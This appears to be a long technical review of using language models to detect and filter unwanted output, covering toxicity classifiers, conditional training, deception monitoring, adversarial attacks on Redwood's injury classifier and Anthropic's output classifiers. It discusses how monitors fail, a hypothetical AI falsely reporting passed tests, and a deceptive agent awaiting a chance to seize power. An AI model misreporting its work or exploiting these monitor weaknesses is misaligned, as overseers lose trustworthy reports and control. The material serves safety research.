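*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) reports an early test of whether base models recognise unwanted text. The researchers showed a model a sentence, asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. For each of six attributes, they used the 10,000 GPT-2-generated sentences that Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, rated most likely to show the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely.

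The smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the largest T5 model, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%. T5 models learn by filling gaps in a text rather than continuing it, so the two models differ in more than size. The test was also easier than real filtering, because it left out the sentences between the two extremes. Even the 2021 results suggest that a large base model trained on ordinary web text has learnt to recognise toxicity.

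Self-diagnosis relies on asking the model a direct question, whereas a conditional classifier compares likelihoods. The second half of the paper tests "self-debiasing", which is closer to a conditional classifier. Schick and colleagues put a line such as "The following text contains a threat:" before the text so far, compared each next word's probability with and without that line, and suppressed the words that the line made more likely. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, this cut the average share of outputs showing an attribute from 39.4% to 17.6%, according to Perspective API. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4. On a sample of 100 prompts, human judges found the attributes less often than the API did, but the share they found also fell by about half, from 25.2% to 12.7%. GPT-2 XL therefore contained enough information about these attributes for a prompted comparison, with no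 extra training, to be useful at least for steering.

The researchers also considered a loop much like this method's, in which the program generates sentences normally and discards those that the model classifies as unwanted. They dismissed it as inefficient and unworkable for a model that constantly produces biased text.

### What happens when the training data lack the behaviour

A large model can still fail to learn a behaviour if its developer has removed examples of it from the training data. Welbl and colleagues deleted every training document with a toxicity score above 0.05, which left 22% of the documents, and trained a language model on the rest. They then trained a toxicity classifier on the model's internal representations. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the same kind of classifier on a model trained on all the documents.

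That is a modest drop, but the classifier was trained on labelled comments. A conditional classifier relies on the model's own predictions of toxic text, which deteriorated more. The loss per token rose by 0.9 (34%) on the most toxic test documents and by 0.17 (7%) on the least toxic. Over a 20-token sentence, a rise of 0.9 per token adds up to 18, whereas the insult in the earlier worked example scored 3.3. The error cancels in the ratio if it is exactly the same in the conditioned model and the reference. If the two errors differ by a fifth of that amount, or 3.6, the difference is larger than the insult's whole score.

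*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trade-off for models trained on two large web corpora, C4 and the Pile. Filtering out toxic documents made a model less likely to generate toxic text but worse at identifying it. Filtering out low-quality documents also made the model worse at identifying toxic text, but it made the model generate more of it. A developer who removes low-quality pages for unrelated reasons could therefore weaken a behaviour filter and increase the number of outputs it needs to reject.

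#### Adding toxic data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice. Keeping the clean text constant matters because the filter used by Welbl and colleagues also removed a lot of harmless text, and the smaller corpus may have caused some of the damage they saw.

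Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose. The researchers also trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, the probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with none, and more of the probes were highly accurate.

To explain this, the researchers use a toy transformer that has to represent 12 features in four dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. The rarer a feature was in the training data, the more its direction overlapped with another feature's. If the same happens to toxicity in a model trained on clean text, a change that suppresses toxicity will also affect an unrelated feature.

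The next test was how well two interventions reduced toxicity. One was a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text. The other, steering, shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from the direction associated with toxicity. These are average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations:

| Training data | No intervention | Prompt | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
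| Clean | 31 | 31 | 13 |
| 10% 4chan | 46 | 25 | 7 |

The prompt results are the most relevant to a conditional classifier, because prompting is a form of conditioning. The same wording lowered the score by 21 points in the model trained on 4chan data but had almost no effect in the model trained without it. On a second set of prompts, about minority groups, that wording helped both models, but it helped the one trained on 4chan data more than twice as much. Strong steering made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, and the benefit was smaller when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

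Self-debiasing gives weaker evidence for the same idea. Schick and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would prefer each equally often. Self-debiasing lowered the rate at which RoBERTa preferred the stereotyped sentence from 65.5% to 58.8%. For BERT-large, a model of similar size, the rate fell from 59.7% to 56.4%. RoBERTa's training data probably contained more biased text, and the researchers suggest that this exposure helped. But RoBERTa also had more bias to remove, and the reductions are fairly close as shares of the excess over 50%, at 43% for RoBERTa and 34% for BERT-large.

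### Is it better to remove the behaviour or to keep it?

Removing a behaviour from the training data lowers its base rate but may also make the filter less able to detect the cases that remain. The odds of the behaviour after filtering are the base odds multiplied by m/(1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false rejection rate. Removal therefore helps if it lowers the base odds by a larger factor than it raises m/(1 − f).

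Welbl and colleagues' strictest data filter cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 from 44% to 17%. If every prompt were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the base rate would have fallen from 2.3% to 0.7%, about a threefold drop. If the classifier's precision and recall both equalled its F1 score, its miss rate rose only from 22% to 27%. On these rough estimates, the fall in the base rate far outweighs the rise in the miss rate. The result could differ for a prompted conditional classifier, which would have no labelled comments to make up for what the model had not learnt.

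The case for adding toxic data to help a filter is weaker than the results of Li and colleagues may suggest. If their toxicity scores are treated as base rates, the 10% share of 4chan data multiplied the odds of toxic output by 1.4 on one set of prompts and 1.9 on the other. To compensate, the filter's miss rate would have to fall by 28% to 47%. Probe accuracy rose by an average of one percentage point, which gives little reason to expect so large a fall. The benefit they found came from steering and prompting, which change what the model writes, whereas a resampling filter has to work with the raised base rate.

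A developer can avoid the conflict by training the generator on clean data and using a separate scoring model, trained on data that includes the behaviour, to compute both probabilities in the ratio. This requires a second round of pretraining unless a suitable scoring model already exists.

### Tagging the behaviour instead of removing it

Conditional training, which marks good and bad text with tags, is meant to get both benefits from one model. Korbak and colleagues compared it with four other ways of using the same quality scores during pretraining, including removing the bad text. They tested all five on three tasks: avoiding toxicity, avoiding personal information, and writing Python code in the standard style.

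Tagging gave the best result or one of the best trade-offs on every task, and reduced unwanted content by up to a factor of ten. According to the forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, removing the bad text was fairly effective but tended to harm the model's abilities. Tagging from the start also worked much better than training a standard model and adding tags only for the last half or tenth of the data. After ten rounds of attack by automatically generated prompts, the tagged models still scored better on toxicity and personal information than the standard models did after one.

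A filter depends on the tagged model still representing the bad text. Korbak and colleagues argue that it must, because it is trained to predict that text too. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, the tagged models did about as well as standard ones. This suggests that tagging does little general damage, but none of those tasks involved detecting the behaviour. The experiments also sampled after the "good" tag, so they do not show how well a comparison of the two tags would classify a finished candidate.

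How the tag is defined matters as much as whether it is present. Korbak and colleagues' "bad" tag covered so much harmless text that it allowed a ratio of only 1.05 against the untagged model. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, scored 2,000-token passages and found that only 4.14% had a toxicity score above 0.5. A tag on those passages alone would allow a ratio of up to 24. But passages that long contain many harmless sentences, which the model would also learn to predict after the tag.

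Prabhumoye and colleagues added either the numerical score or a sentence describing the text as toxic or non-toxic. Li and colleagues reproduced the version with sentences, which lowered average toxicity from 41 to 19 on prompts about minority groups, but only from 31 to 30 on prompts that provoke toxic text. A condition that works well in one setting can do almost nothing in another. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google also used the technique on a large model, PaLM 2, adding control tokens based on toxicity scores to part of its training data.

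#### Reading the tag's probability

*How to Control an LLM's Behavior* proposes tagging deceit in the training data and then monitoring the probability the model assigns to the "deceit" tag at each step of its output. The post argues that the labelling classifier would only need to recognise deceit by people who were not trying to fool it, which is easier than catching a highly capable AI in a lie. But the model learns from the classifier's labels, so it will also miss the kinds of deceit the classifier misses, unless it happens to generalise beyond them. The post also accepts that the approach probably would not cover kinds of misbehaviour that no human has shown.

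The warning token in *Safety Pretraining*, which makes up about one token in 21 of an unsafe passage, can be read in a similar way. A model that has learnt this pattern should give the warning token a probability of about 4.8% if the passage is certainly unsafe, and 1% if there is a one in five chance that it is unsafe. However, the absence of the token is evidence that a passage is safe, because at that rate fewer than 1% of unsafe passages would run for 100 tokens without one. A well-trained model would therefore treat a long candidate without warning tokens as safe. A conditional classifier avoids most of this problem by putting the token before the candidate.

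### What a condition selects

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats alignment in general as conditioning a base model on evidence about what people want. The result then depends on what the evidence picks out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model's training data as the output of a camera pointed at the world. A prompt can specify what the camera recorded, but not what was true. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera, the recording looks the same as if the diamond were still there. Conditioning on a recording that shows the diamond therefore includes both cases.

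The same limit applies to each way of building a conditioned model, because none of them selects the behaviour itself. A prompt selects the kind of text that tends to follow it, a tag selects text that the labelling classifier scored in a certain way, and fine-tuning selects text like the examples.

This is a serious difficulty for deceit. A prompt announcing that the next text is deceptive selects texts that carry such an announcement. These are mostly stories, exposés and discussions of lying, because successful liars do not label their lies.

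#### A worked failure

Suppose a developer conditions a model with the words "The following was written by a deceptive AI", and 90% of the text the model would generate after those words is fiction. The other 10% is realistic deception during ordinary work. The developer rejects any candidate with a ratio above 5 (a score of 1.6). One candidate is a robot villain's speech in a story the user asked for. The other is a report that a program passed all its tests, when three had failed. The invented figures below give each candidate's probability relative to the base model.

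| Candidate | Ratio in fiction | Ratio in realistic deception | Combined ratio | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain's speech | 30 | 1 | 27.1 | 3.3 | rejected |
| False test report | 0.1 | 20 | 2.1 | 0.7 | accepted |

The combined ratio is 0.9 times the first figure plus 0.1 times the second. As a result, the filter wrongly passes the false report and wrongly rejects the villain's speech. The model has learnt realistic deception, and on that evidence alone it would have scored the false report at 3.0 and the villain's speech at zero, but fiction has nine times as much weight in the combined ratio.

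Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a model might continue a prompt for serious research with a parody. They suggest conditioning on more observations, such as a reliable web address, a date other than April 1st, or reports from other sources. If a more detailed condition reduced the fictional share in the example to 10%, the villain's speech would have a ratio of 3.9 and pass, and the false report would have a ratio of 18 and fail. The user's own prompt may also help, since few stories begin with a request for software test results.

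Extra details can also select the wrong documents. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an assistant model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. The added detail selected documents whose writers claim to have solved the problem, whether or not they have.

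How a model distinguishes fact from fiction can also depend on superficial cues. In Hubinger and colleagues' informal tests, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 often judged news articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It did not flag an article about snow in New York in July.

#### Speakers, negations and descriptions

A condition about AI deception may also measure whether an AI wrote the text. When Hubinger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write an article on the future of AI, the article ended with a line saying that an AI writer had written it. A model that can recognise machine-written text may assign all such text a higher probability after a prompt that mentions an AI, and the filter's candidates are all machine-written. Using "an honest AI" as the reference would cancel this effect.

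The wording of the honest condition needs care. Schick and colleagues point out that a text introduced as "not racist" is probably still connected with racism, because people don't introduce unrelated text, such as a remark about the sunshine, that way. An absence model built by negating the behaviour's description therefore represents borderline text rather than acceptable text in general.

Longer descriptions can work better than labels. In the self-debiasing experiments, full descriptions of the six attributes reduced unwanted text slightly more than a list of keywords such as "rude" and "violent", and raised perplexity slightly less. In the self-diagnosis experiments, smaller models did no better than chance when the question mentioned "toxic language" without defining it.

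#### Behaviour that the model has never seen

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can predict a malign, highly capable AI without having seen examples of one, provided it can infer, as people can, that such a system could exist and what it might do. If they are right, a conditional classifier might detect a kind of deception missing from its training data. But the score would compare the candidate with the model's prediction of that deception. A real system that deceived in a different way would not match the prediction, and it might be closer to the model's representation of honesty.

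### Calibration under unusual conditions

Pretraining rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities on average over its training text. It does little to correct the model's probabilities under conditions that are rare in that text, so a model that is well calibrated in general can be badly calibrated after a sentence about deceptive AIs. The forum post *Conditioning Generative Models*, which explores ways to test a simulated AI researcher by changing the prompt, says that its ideas depend on the model remaining accurate under any condition. If the model does not, most of the proposed uses become much less plausible.

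Within one prompt, a filter that applies a threshold to the ratio only needs the scores to rank the candidates correctly. An error that raises every score by the same amount does no harm if the developer sets the threshold from labelled examples. Schick and colleagues did this for self-diagnosis, choosing each threshold from 2,000 examples instead of using 50%. Errors that vary with style or topic change the ranking, and moving the threshold cannot correct them.

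### Evidence in the text at hand

Even a perfect model cannot detect a behaviour that leaves no trace in the text. Toxicity normally does leave evidence there, although people disagree on some cases. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure whether satire, quotations of toxic remarks, or rudeness towards a hateful group should count as toxic.

Sycophancy is detectable if the model can work out the right answer. Suppose a user asks for confirmation that 17 × 6 is 112 (it is 102), and the candidate is "Yes, that's right." A flatterer says yes 95% of the time, whether or not the user is right. An honest assistant that can do the sum says yes 95% of the time when the user is right and 5% of the time when the user is wrong. A yes to a correct sum is therefore equally likely from either, but a yes to this one is 19 times as likely from the flatterer, which is a clear signal. If the model cannot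 do the sum, it might give an honest assistant a 50% chance of saying yes in both cases. A yes would then be 1.9 times as likely from the flatterer whether the user is right or wrong.

The score cannot separate false statements from true ones when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose a user asks when a village bridge was built, and the model can only narrow the answer down to 20 equally likely years. The base model names each year 5% of the time, so 95% of its answers are false. A model conditioned on falsehood also names each year 5% of the time, because it cannot tell which year is correct. Every answer, including the correct one, therefore has a ratio of 1 and a score of zero.

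The model in this example has learnt what falsehood is, applies the condition correctly and is perfectly calibrated. A threshold on the score above zero would accept every year, whereas a threshold on the probability of falsehood would reject them all, since each is 95% likely to be wrong. The second filter is more useful because it would still accept "I don't know", if the base model ever produces that answer.

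With deception, the model may lack knowledge of the behaviour, and the deceiver may also deliberately hide the evidence. *Conditioning Generative Models* describes a prompt that introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who does well on a set of research tasks. The prompt is consistent with a helpful Alice, an overconfident Alice who was lucky, and a deceptive Alice who is waiting for her chance. The post suggests adding evidence of ability to exclude the overconfident Alice, and describing a tempting chance to seize power to expose the deceptive one. It acknowledges that this would not expose an Alice who only ever misbehaves subtly. As long as the deceptive and the helpful Alice would write the same answer, the ratio for that answer is 1.

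### When the same model writes and scores

Using one network for the generator and the classifier can give both the same blind spots. Suppose 10% of candidates show the behaviour, and a tenth of those look exactly like acceptable text to the model. The classifier wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable candidates and wrongly passes 5% of the unwanted ones it can recognise. Then 1.6% of the outputs that pass show the behaviour, and the model can't recognise about two thirds of those. If the threshold were strict enough to catch every recognisable case but also rejected half of the acceptable candidates, the rate would only fall to 1.1%. An even stricter threshold wouldn't lower it further, because it would remove acceptable and unrecognised candidates in equal proportion.

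One reply is that judging an output is often easier than producing one. Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely true in general, because some facts, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to generate. They also note that the opposite may hold for some kinds of problem.

The argument fits some classifiers better than others. A judge that can reason step by step or run code can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but a conditional classifier does not. It processes the candidate once, using next-token predictions from the same model that produced it, with a different condition in front. Its only advantages over the generator are that condition and the ability to add up evidence over the whole text.

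Whether those advantages are enough depends on why the model produces the behaviour. A base model writes insults because it imitates people who write them, and Schick and colleagues' results show that a model can recognise such text in its own output. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that language models tend to continue buggy code with more bugs, because that is what usually follows. In such cases the model may have the information needed to detect the fault, and a condition can make it use that information. But if the model writes a falsehood because it has the fact wrong, adding a condition does not correct the error.

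A second model trained on different data could help with the latter kind of error, since two models trained on the same websites are likely to have learned many of the same falsehoods. In the self-diagnosis experiments, the largest T5 model judged GPT-2's sentences more accurately than any version of GPT-2 did. T5 was also much larger, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from using a different model.

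### Checks before relying on the score

You can check what the condition selects by drawing 100 texts from the conditioned model, then reading and labelling them. If most of the texts that follow "a deceptive AI" are science fiction, the filter will mostly detect science fiction.

The developer should score held-out labelled examples, drawn from the base model's outputs on realistic prompts. They should include acceptable texts that share the behaviour's usual style, such as villains' speeches and quoted insults, and unwanted texts that lack it, such as polite falsehoods. If the filter catches all of 60 unwanted examples, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate on such examples is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 examples, again with no misses. For deception by an AI, it is hard to find enough examples with trustworthy labels.

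A developer can check the score by rephrasing the condition. If the score measures the behaviour, scores from five different descriptions of it should rank the candidates in much the same order. Schick and colleagues found that replacing single words in their question had little effect, but removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced accuracy for almost all the models. A developer should therefore vary the format as well as the words. The developer can also try a condition with the same topic and the opposite behaviour. If a candidate becomes more likely after both "a deceptive AI" and "an honest AI", the increase is probably due to the mention of an AI.

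If a candidate's ratio against the unconditioned model exceeds one over the labelled base rate, the conditioned model represents something narrower than the behaviour, or something else. If more than a fifth of the base model's candidates have ratios above 5, in a sample big enough to rule out chance, the likely cause is a programming error, such as scoring with trimmed probabilities. Passing both tests proves little, because a model that ignores the condition gives every candidate a ratio of 1, which is within both limits but filters nothing.

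## What filtering removed and distorted in experiments

Two experiments from the early 2020s measured in detail how resampling changes a model's outputs when a program uses a good but imperfect classifier to discard and redraw candidates. Welbl and colleagues filtered toxic text, and Ziegler and colleagues filtered descriptions of injury. Both groups used separately trained classifiers, so their experiments test only the resampling half of the method, not whether a behaviour score would classify as well as those classifiers do.

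### Filtering toxic text

Welbl and colleagues generated text with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the web corpus C4. Their filter, a version of BERT fine-tuned on online comments, reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out comments. They used the loop described earlier, with a threshold of 0.01, up to four draws, and the lowest-scoring candidate as the fallback. They measured the results with a different classifier, Perspective API, because a filter tested against its own scores would look better than it is.

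The researchers used 100,000 prompts from English web text, some toxic and some not, and also generated text without a prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations, each 20 tokens long, scored above 0.5 for toxicity. PPLM is Plug-and-Play Language Models, the steering method described earlier. The researchers tested it on only 10,000 prompts.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
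|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 16% | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 5% | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training-data filter | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest data filter and output filter | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| All three | under 1% | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than either of the other methods alone. Adding the data filter helped most on toxic prompts, where it had lowered the base rate before the output filter ran.

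The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 overstates how often a user would see one. If all the prompts in a group had the same base rate, the output filter would have cut the share of toxic outputs about fivefold on toxic prompts, from 7.8% to 1.5%, and about elevenfold on non-toxic ones, from 2.3% to 0.2%. A filter with fixed error rates and no limit on draws would reduce the odds of a toxic output by the same factor in both groups. The weaker result on toxic prompts could mean that the classifier was less accurate on those continuations, or that the loop more often reached its draw limit and returned a candidate it had already rejected.

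Twenty tokens is often too little text to judge, and a cut in the middle of a word can leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. The researchers therefore repeated the test with continuations of up to 100 tokens that ended at a complete sentence. The output filter reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 86% to 29% on toxic prompts and from 37% to 2% on non-toxic ones.

#### Human ratings

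People also rated 300 continuations for each method, with at least three raters per text. The average toxicity they reported fell too, largely in line with the automatic scores. The raters agreed only moderately, with an agreement score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Output filtering barely changed the other rated qualities. Comprehensibility stayed at 0.98, consistency with the prompt rose from 0.92 to 0.93, and grammar fell from 0.98 to 0.97. Each text was rated on its own, so these ratings would not show whether a certain kind of text had become rare.

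#### Why the remaining alarms were mostly false

After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective API still rated as very likely toxic were harmless according to the raters. One, with a score of 0.95, advertised lessons in the double bass and bassoon. Another, at 0.90, described a beer with a hint of fennel.

Base rates partly explain this. Suppose an evaluating classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000. If 2% of outputs are toxic, 94% of the texts it flags are toxic. If a filter reduces the toxic share to 0.05%, only 29% of the flagged texts are toxic. The filter also removes the texts that both its own classifier and the evaluating classifier would flag, so the flagged texts that remain are disproportionately ones on which the two classifiers disagree.

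The correlation between Perspective API's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.49 without any intervention to 0.35 with output filtering, and to 0.17 when the researchers added the strictest data filter. It returned to 0.49 when they also added PPLM. Still, a developer who kept tightening a filter to reduce the remaining automatic flags could end up removing mostly harmless text.

### Bias from false rejections

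Toxicity classifiers make some mistakes more often on text about, or by, particular groups. Hateful comments often name the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unfiltered model's continuations but in 4.1% of those that Perspective API scored above 0.5. Among the flagged continuations from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the figure was 30.2%. One of the researchers inspected 50 continuations and judged 32% false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

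Classifiers can also penalise a dialect. Perspective API scored 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in a variety associated with white Americans.

A resampling loop can hide the resulting harm. Suppose 10% of a model's acceptable outputs mention a minority group, and the filter wrongly rejects 40% of these but only 5% of the rest. With resampling, users see an acceptable text about something else instead of a refusal they could complain about, and the share of acceptable outputs that mention the group falls from 10% to 6.6%.

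#### What a conditional classifier might inherit

A conditional classifier could have the same bias. If its conditioned model learnt from texts like the flagged ones, the word "gay" would be about six times as likely under that model as under the base model (4.1% against 0.7%). That would add about 1.8 to the behaviour score, which is enough to exceed a threshold set at a ratio of 5. With a good model, the harmless words around it would lower the score again, but with a weak one, the name of the group could be enough to get a harmless text filtered out.

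Using an absence model as the reference does not remove this bias if acceptable text mentions the group less often than toxic text does. The developer could choose examples so that each group is mentioned equally often in both models' training data. A group's name alone would then contribute little to the score.

#### What the researchers measured for each kind of filter

Most of the evidence on bias in this experiment concerns training-data filtering. The researchers measured how much worse each filtered model became at predicting text about different groups. Before filtering, the loss per token was almost the same for sentences about male and female actors, at 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering the training data raised both losses, but more for sentences about women. Among the four ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had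 predicted those best.

The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for the other tweets. The unfiltered model already predicted the African-American English tweets worse, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for the others, probably because the dialect makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4.

| Possible effect | Training-data filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Less toxic output | Automatic scores and human ratings | Automatic scores and human ratings |
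| Worse coverage of some groups | Measured increases in loss | Upper limits on the increase in loss |
| Worse coverage of a dialect | Measured increases in loss | No comparable measurement |
| Flagged outputs that name a group | Share rose from 4.1% to 30.2% for "gay" | No comparable measurement |

The data-filtering results do not apply directly to the output filter, because it uses a different classifier and does not change the generator's weights. They do show that this kind of bias can be large enough to change what a model writes.

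### Why a low loss does not show that a filter is fair

An increase in loss can show that a filter has damaged coverage of a subject, but a small increase does not rule out severe damage, because of the limit mentioned earlier. Welbl and colleagues prove that limit for a filter that accepts every text with at least a small probability ε. Without this minimum, a document that the filter never accepted would have a probability of zero and an infinite loss.

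Let c(y) be the probability that the filter accepts text y. The filtered distribution is then

q(y) = p(y) × c(y) / Z

where p is the base model's distribution and Z is the average of c(y) over the base model's outputs. An average of probabilities is at most 1, so dividing by Z can't make the result smaller. Since c(y) is at least ε,

q(y) ≥ ε × p(y)

Taking logarithms, reversing the signs and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

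−ln q(y)/n ≤ −ln p(y)/n + (−ln ε)/n

The left side is the loss per token after filtering, and the first term on the right is the loss per token before filtering. The increase is therefore at most −ln(ε)/n. The filter reduces the document's probability only once, so the increase per token shrinks as the document gets longer.

The proof holds whichever texts the filter rejects. Suppose a filter treats every biography of an actress as toxic and accepts only one in 100 million. For a biography of 500 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.037 per token. The loss on C4 was 0.25 higher for a model with 417 million parameters than for the one with 1.4 billion. Judged by loss, a filter that removed almost every biography of an actress would therefore look much less harmful than a switch to a smaller model.

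#### Reading rejection rates from the loss

Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on the increase in loss for threshold filters with ε at one in 100 million. They used sentences from Wikipedia:

| Subject of the sentences | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Female actors | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Asian Americans | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| African Americans | 0.05 | 0.24 |
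| European Americans | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The seemingly small differences between groups can be converted into rejection rates. The calculation leaves out Z, so an accepted sentence adds nothing to the figure and a rejected one adds −ln(ε)/n, or 18.4/n. If the sentences averaged 30 tokens, the stricter filter rejected about a third of those about European Americans and about half of those about Hispanic Americans. These shares depend on the assumed length, but if sentences about the two groups were similarly long, the filter rejected those about Hispanic Americans about 40% more often, whatever that length was.

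The sentences come from an encyclopaedia, so nearly all of the rejections were probably false. The pattern does not simply follow minority status. Asian Americans and European Americans have the same figure at the stricter threshold, and African Americans have the highest at the looser one.

The proof does not cover the four-draw loop the researchers used to generate text. That loop returns a rejected text only when all four candidates fail and that text has the lowest score among them, so its chance of returning a very high-scoring text can be far below any fixed ε.

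A developer can avoid these difficulties by running acceptable texts about each group, and in each dialect, through the filter and counting how many it rejects. Those texts should come from the generator, since Wikipedia sentences may be easier or harder to classify than the generator's outputs.

### Filtering injuries from stories

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research wanted a filter that would almost never fail. Their system received three sentences of a story and had to add one more without introducing an injury. The generator was GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction. The classifier was DeBERTa, with 304 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 166,000 labelled examples and treated "unsure" labels as injuries to make it cautious.

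#### Setting the threshold by quality

The researchers looked for the strictest threshold that would not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories:

1. They generated many completions for each prompt without a filter and asked people which of two was better, counting a tie as half a win for each.
2. For each possible threshold, they used these ratings to simulate how often people would prefer the filtered system's output to an unfiltered one. A rate of 50% means that filtering makes no difference.
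3. They chose the strictest threshold at which they could be confident that the rate was above 48%, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval.

The resulting thresholds were strict enough to reject any completion to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. The researchers then tested the filter on 5,000 new prompts, and each classifier on about 100,000 random examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. They also trained the classifiers in the later rows on examples written to fool earlier versions.

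| Training examples | Injuries missed | False rejection rate | Preference for filtered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| Adding examples written by hand | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| Adding automatic paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Adding examples written with software help | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The filter discarded about a quarter of the acceptable completions, but readers hardly noticed. A program that blocked instead of resampling could not use that threshold, because it would refuse about a quarter of harmless requests. This result is the strongest experimental support for the advice to set a stricter threshold when resampling than when blocking. However, readers' average preference would not show whether harmless fight scenes or hospital visits had become rare.

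Before filtering, 2.4% of the random examples contained an injury. Of the examples the first classifier accepted, about one in 36,000 did. The rate in the loop's own outputs could be higher. During resampling, the filter rejected 50–60% of candidates, compared with about 25% of random examples, most likely because the loop draws more candidates for prompts where the filter often rejects them. An injury is also most likely to get past the filter on those prompts.

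Each classifier had only two or three misses in the test, which is too few to rank them. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

#### Attacking the classifier

To find failures that random testing would miss, the researchers paid contractors to write examples describing injuries that the classifier would accept. Software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that lowered it. Adding the successful examples to the training data raised the average time contractors needed to find another from 13 to 26 minutes with the software, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

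In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022) later wrote that the project had fallen well short of its goal of a system with no known failures. The classifier still missed injuries in random samples, and training on attacks had not reduced that failure rate. He also said that the team's first announcement had been too positive.

After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes writing an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below the threshold. The death came after a peaceful conversation in a garden, and the character's last words were a meaningless list of patrol vehicles and watercraft.

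Ziegler suggested several causes. The contractors had mostly written borderline cases, so the classifier had little training on blatant ones. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier rated over 99% of the software-assisted examples in a held-out set as harmless, although most contained injuries. He suspected much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of an attack, which would not help against other kinds of attack.

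In a comment under the post, a reader reported that GPT-3 also missed the injury when asked directly but found it when told to go through the text step by step. Another member of the team replied that they would expect a different model to get the example right, since the attack had targeted the team's classifier. The relevant test is how hard it is to find a new example that the new model gets wrong.

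A conditional classifier may be open to a similar attack. The insult in the earlier worked example scored 3.3. Adding 20 words that are slightly more typical of ordinary text, each lowering the score by 0.1, would bring the total down to 1.3, and the insult would pass a threshold of 1.6. However, the contractors could write both the prompt and the completion. An attacker who controls only the prompt would have to make the generator produce the extra words.

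### Output classifiers in deployed systems

Companies have since applied classifiers to the outputs of far larger models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its model Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses it to generate training examples for two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for Claude's output.

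After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program stops the answer and does not sample another. Users can read the reply as the model writes it, which a filter on complete outputs cannot allow, but they will already have seen the beginning of any answer that is stopped. The method also depends on the program stopping in time. During testing, a flaw let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

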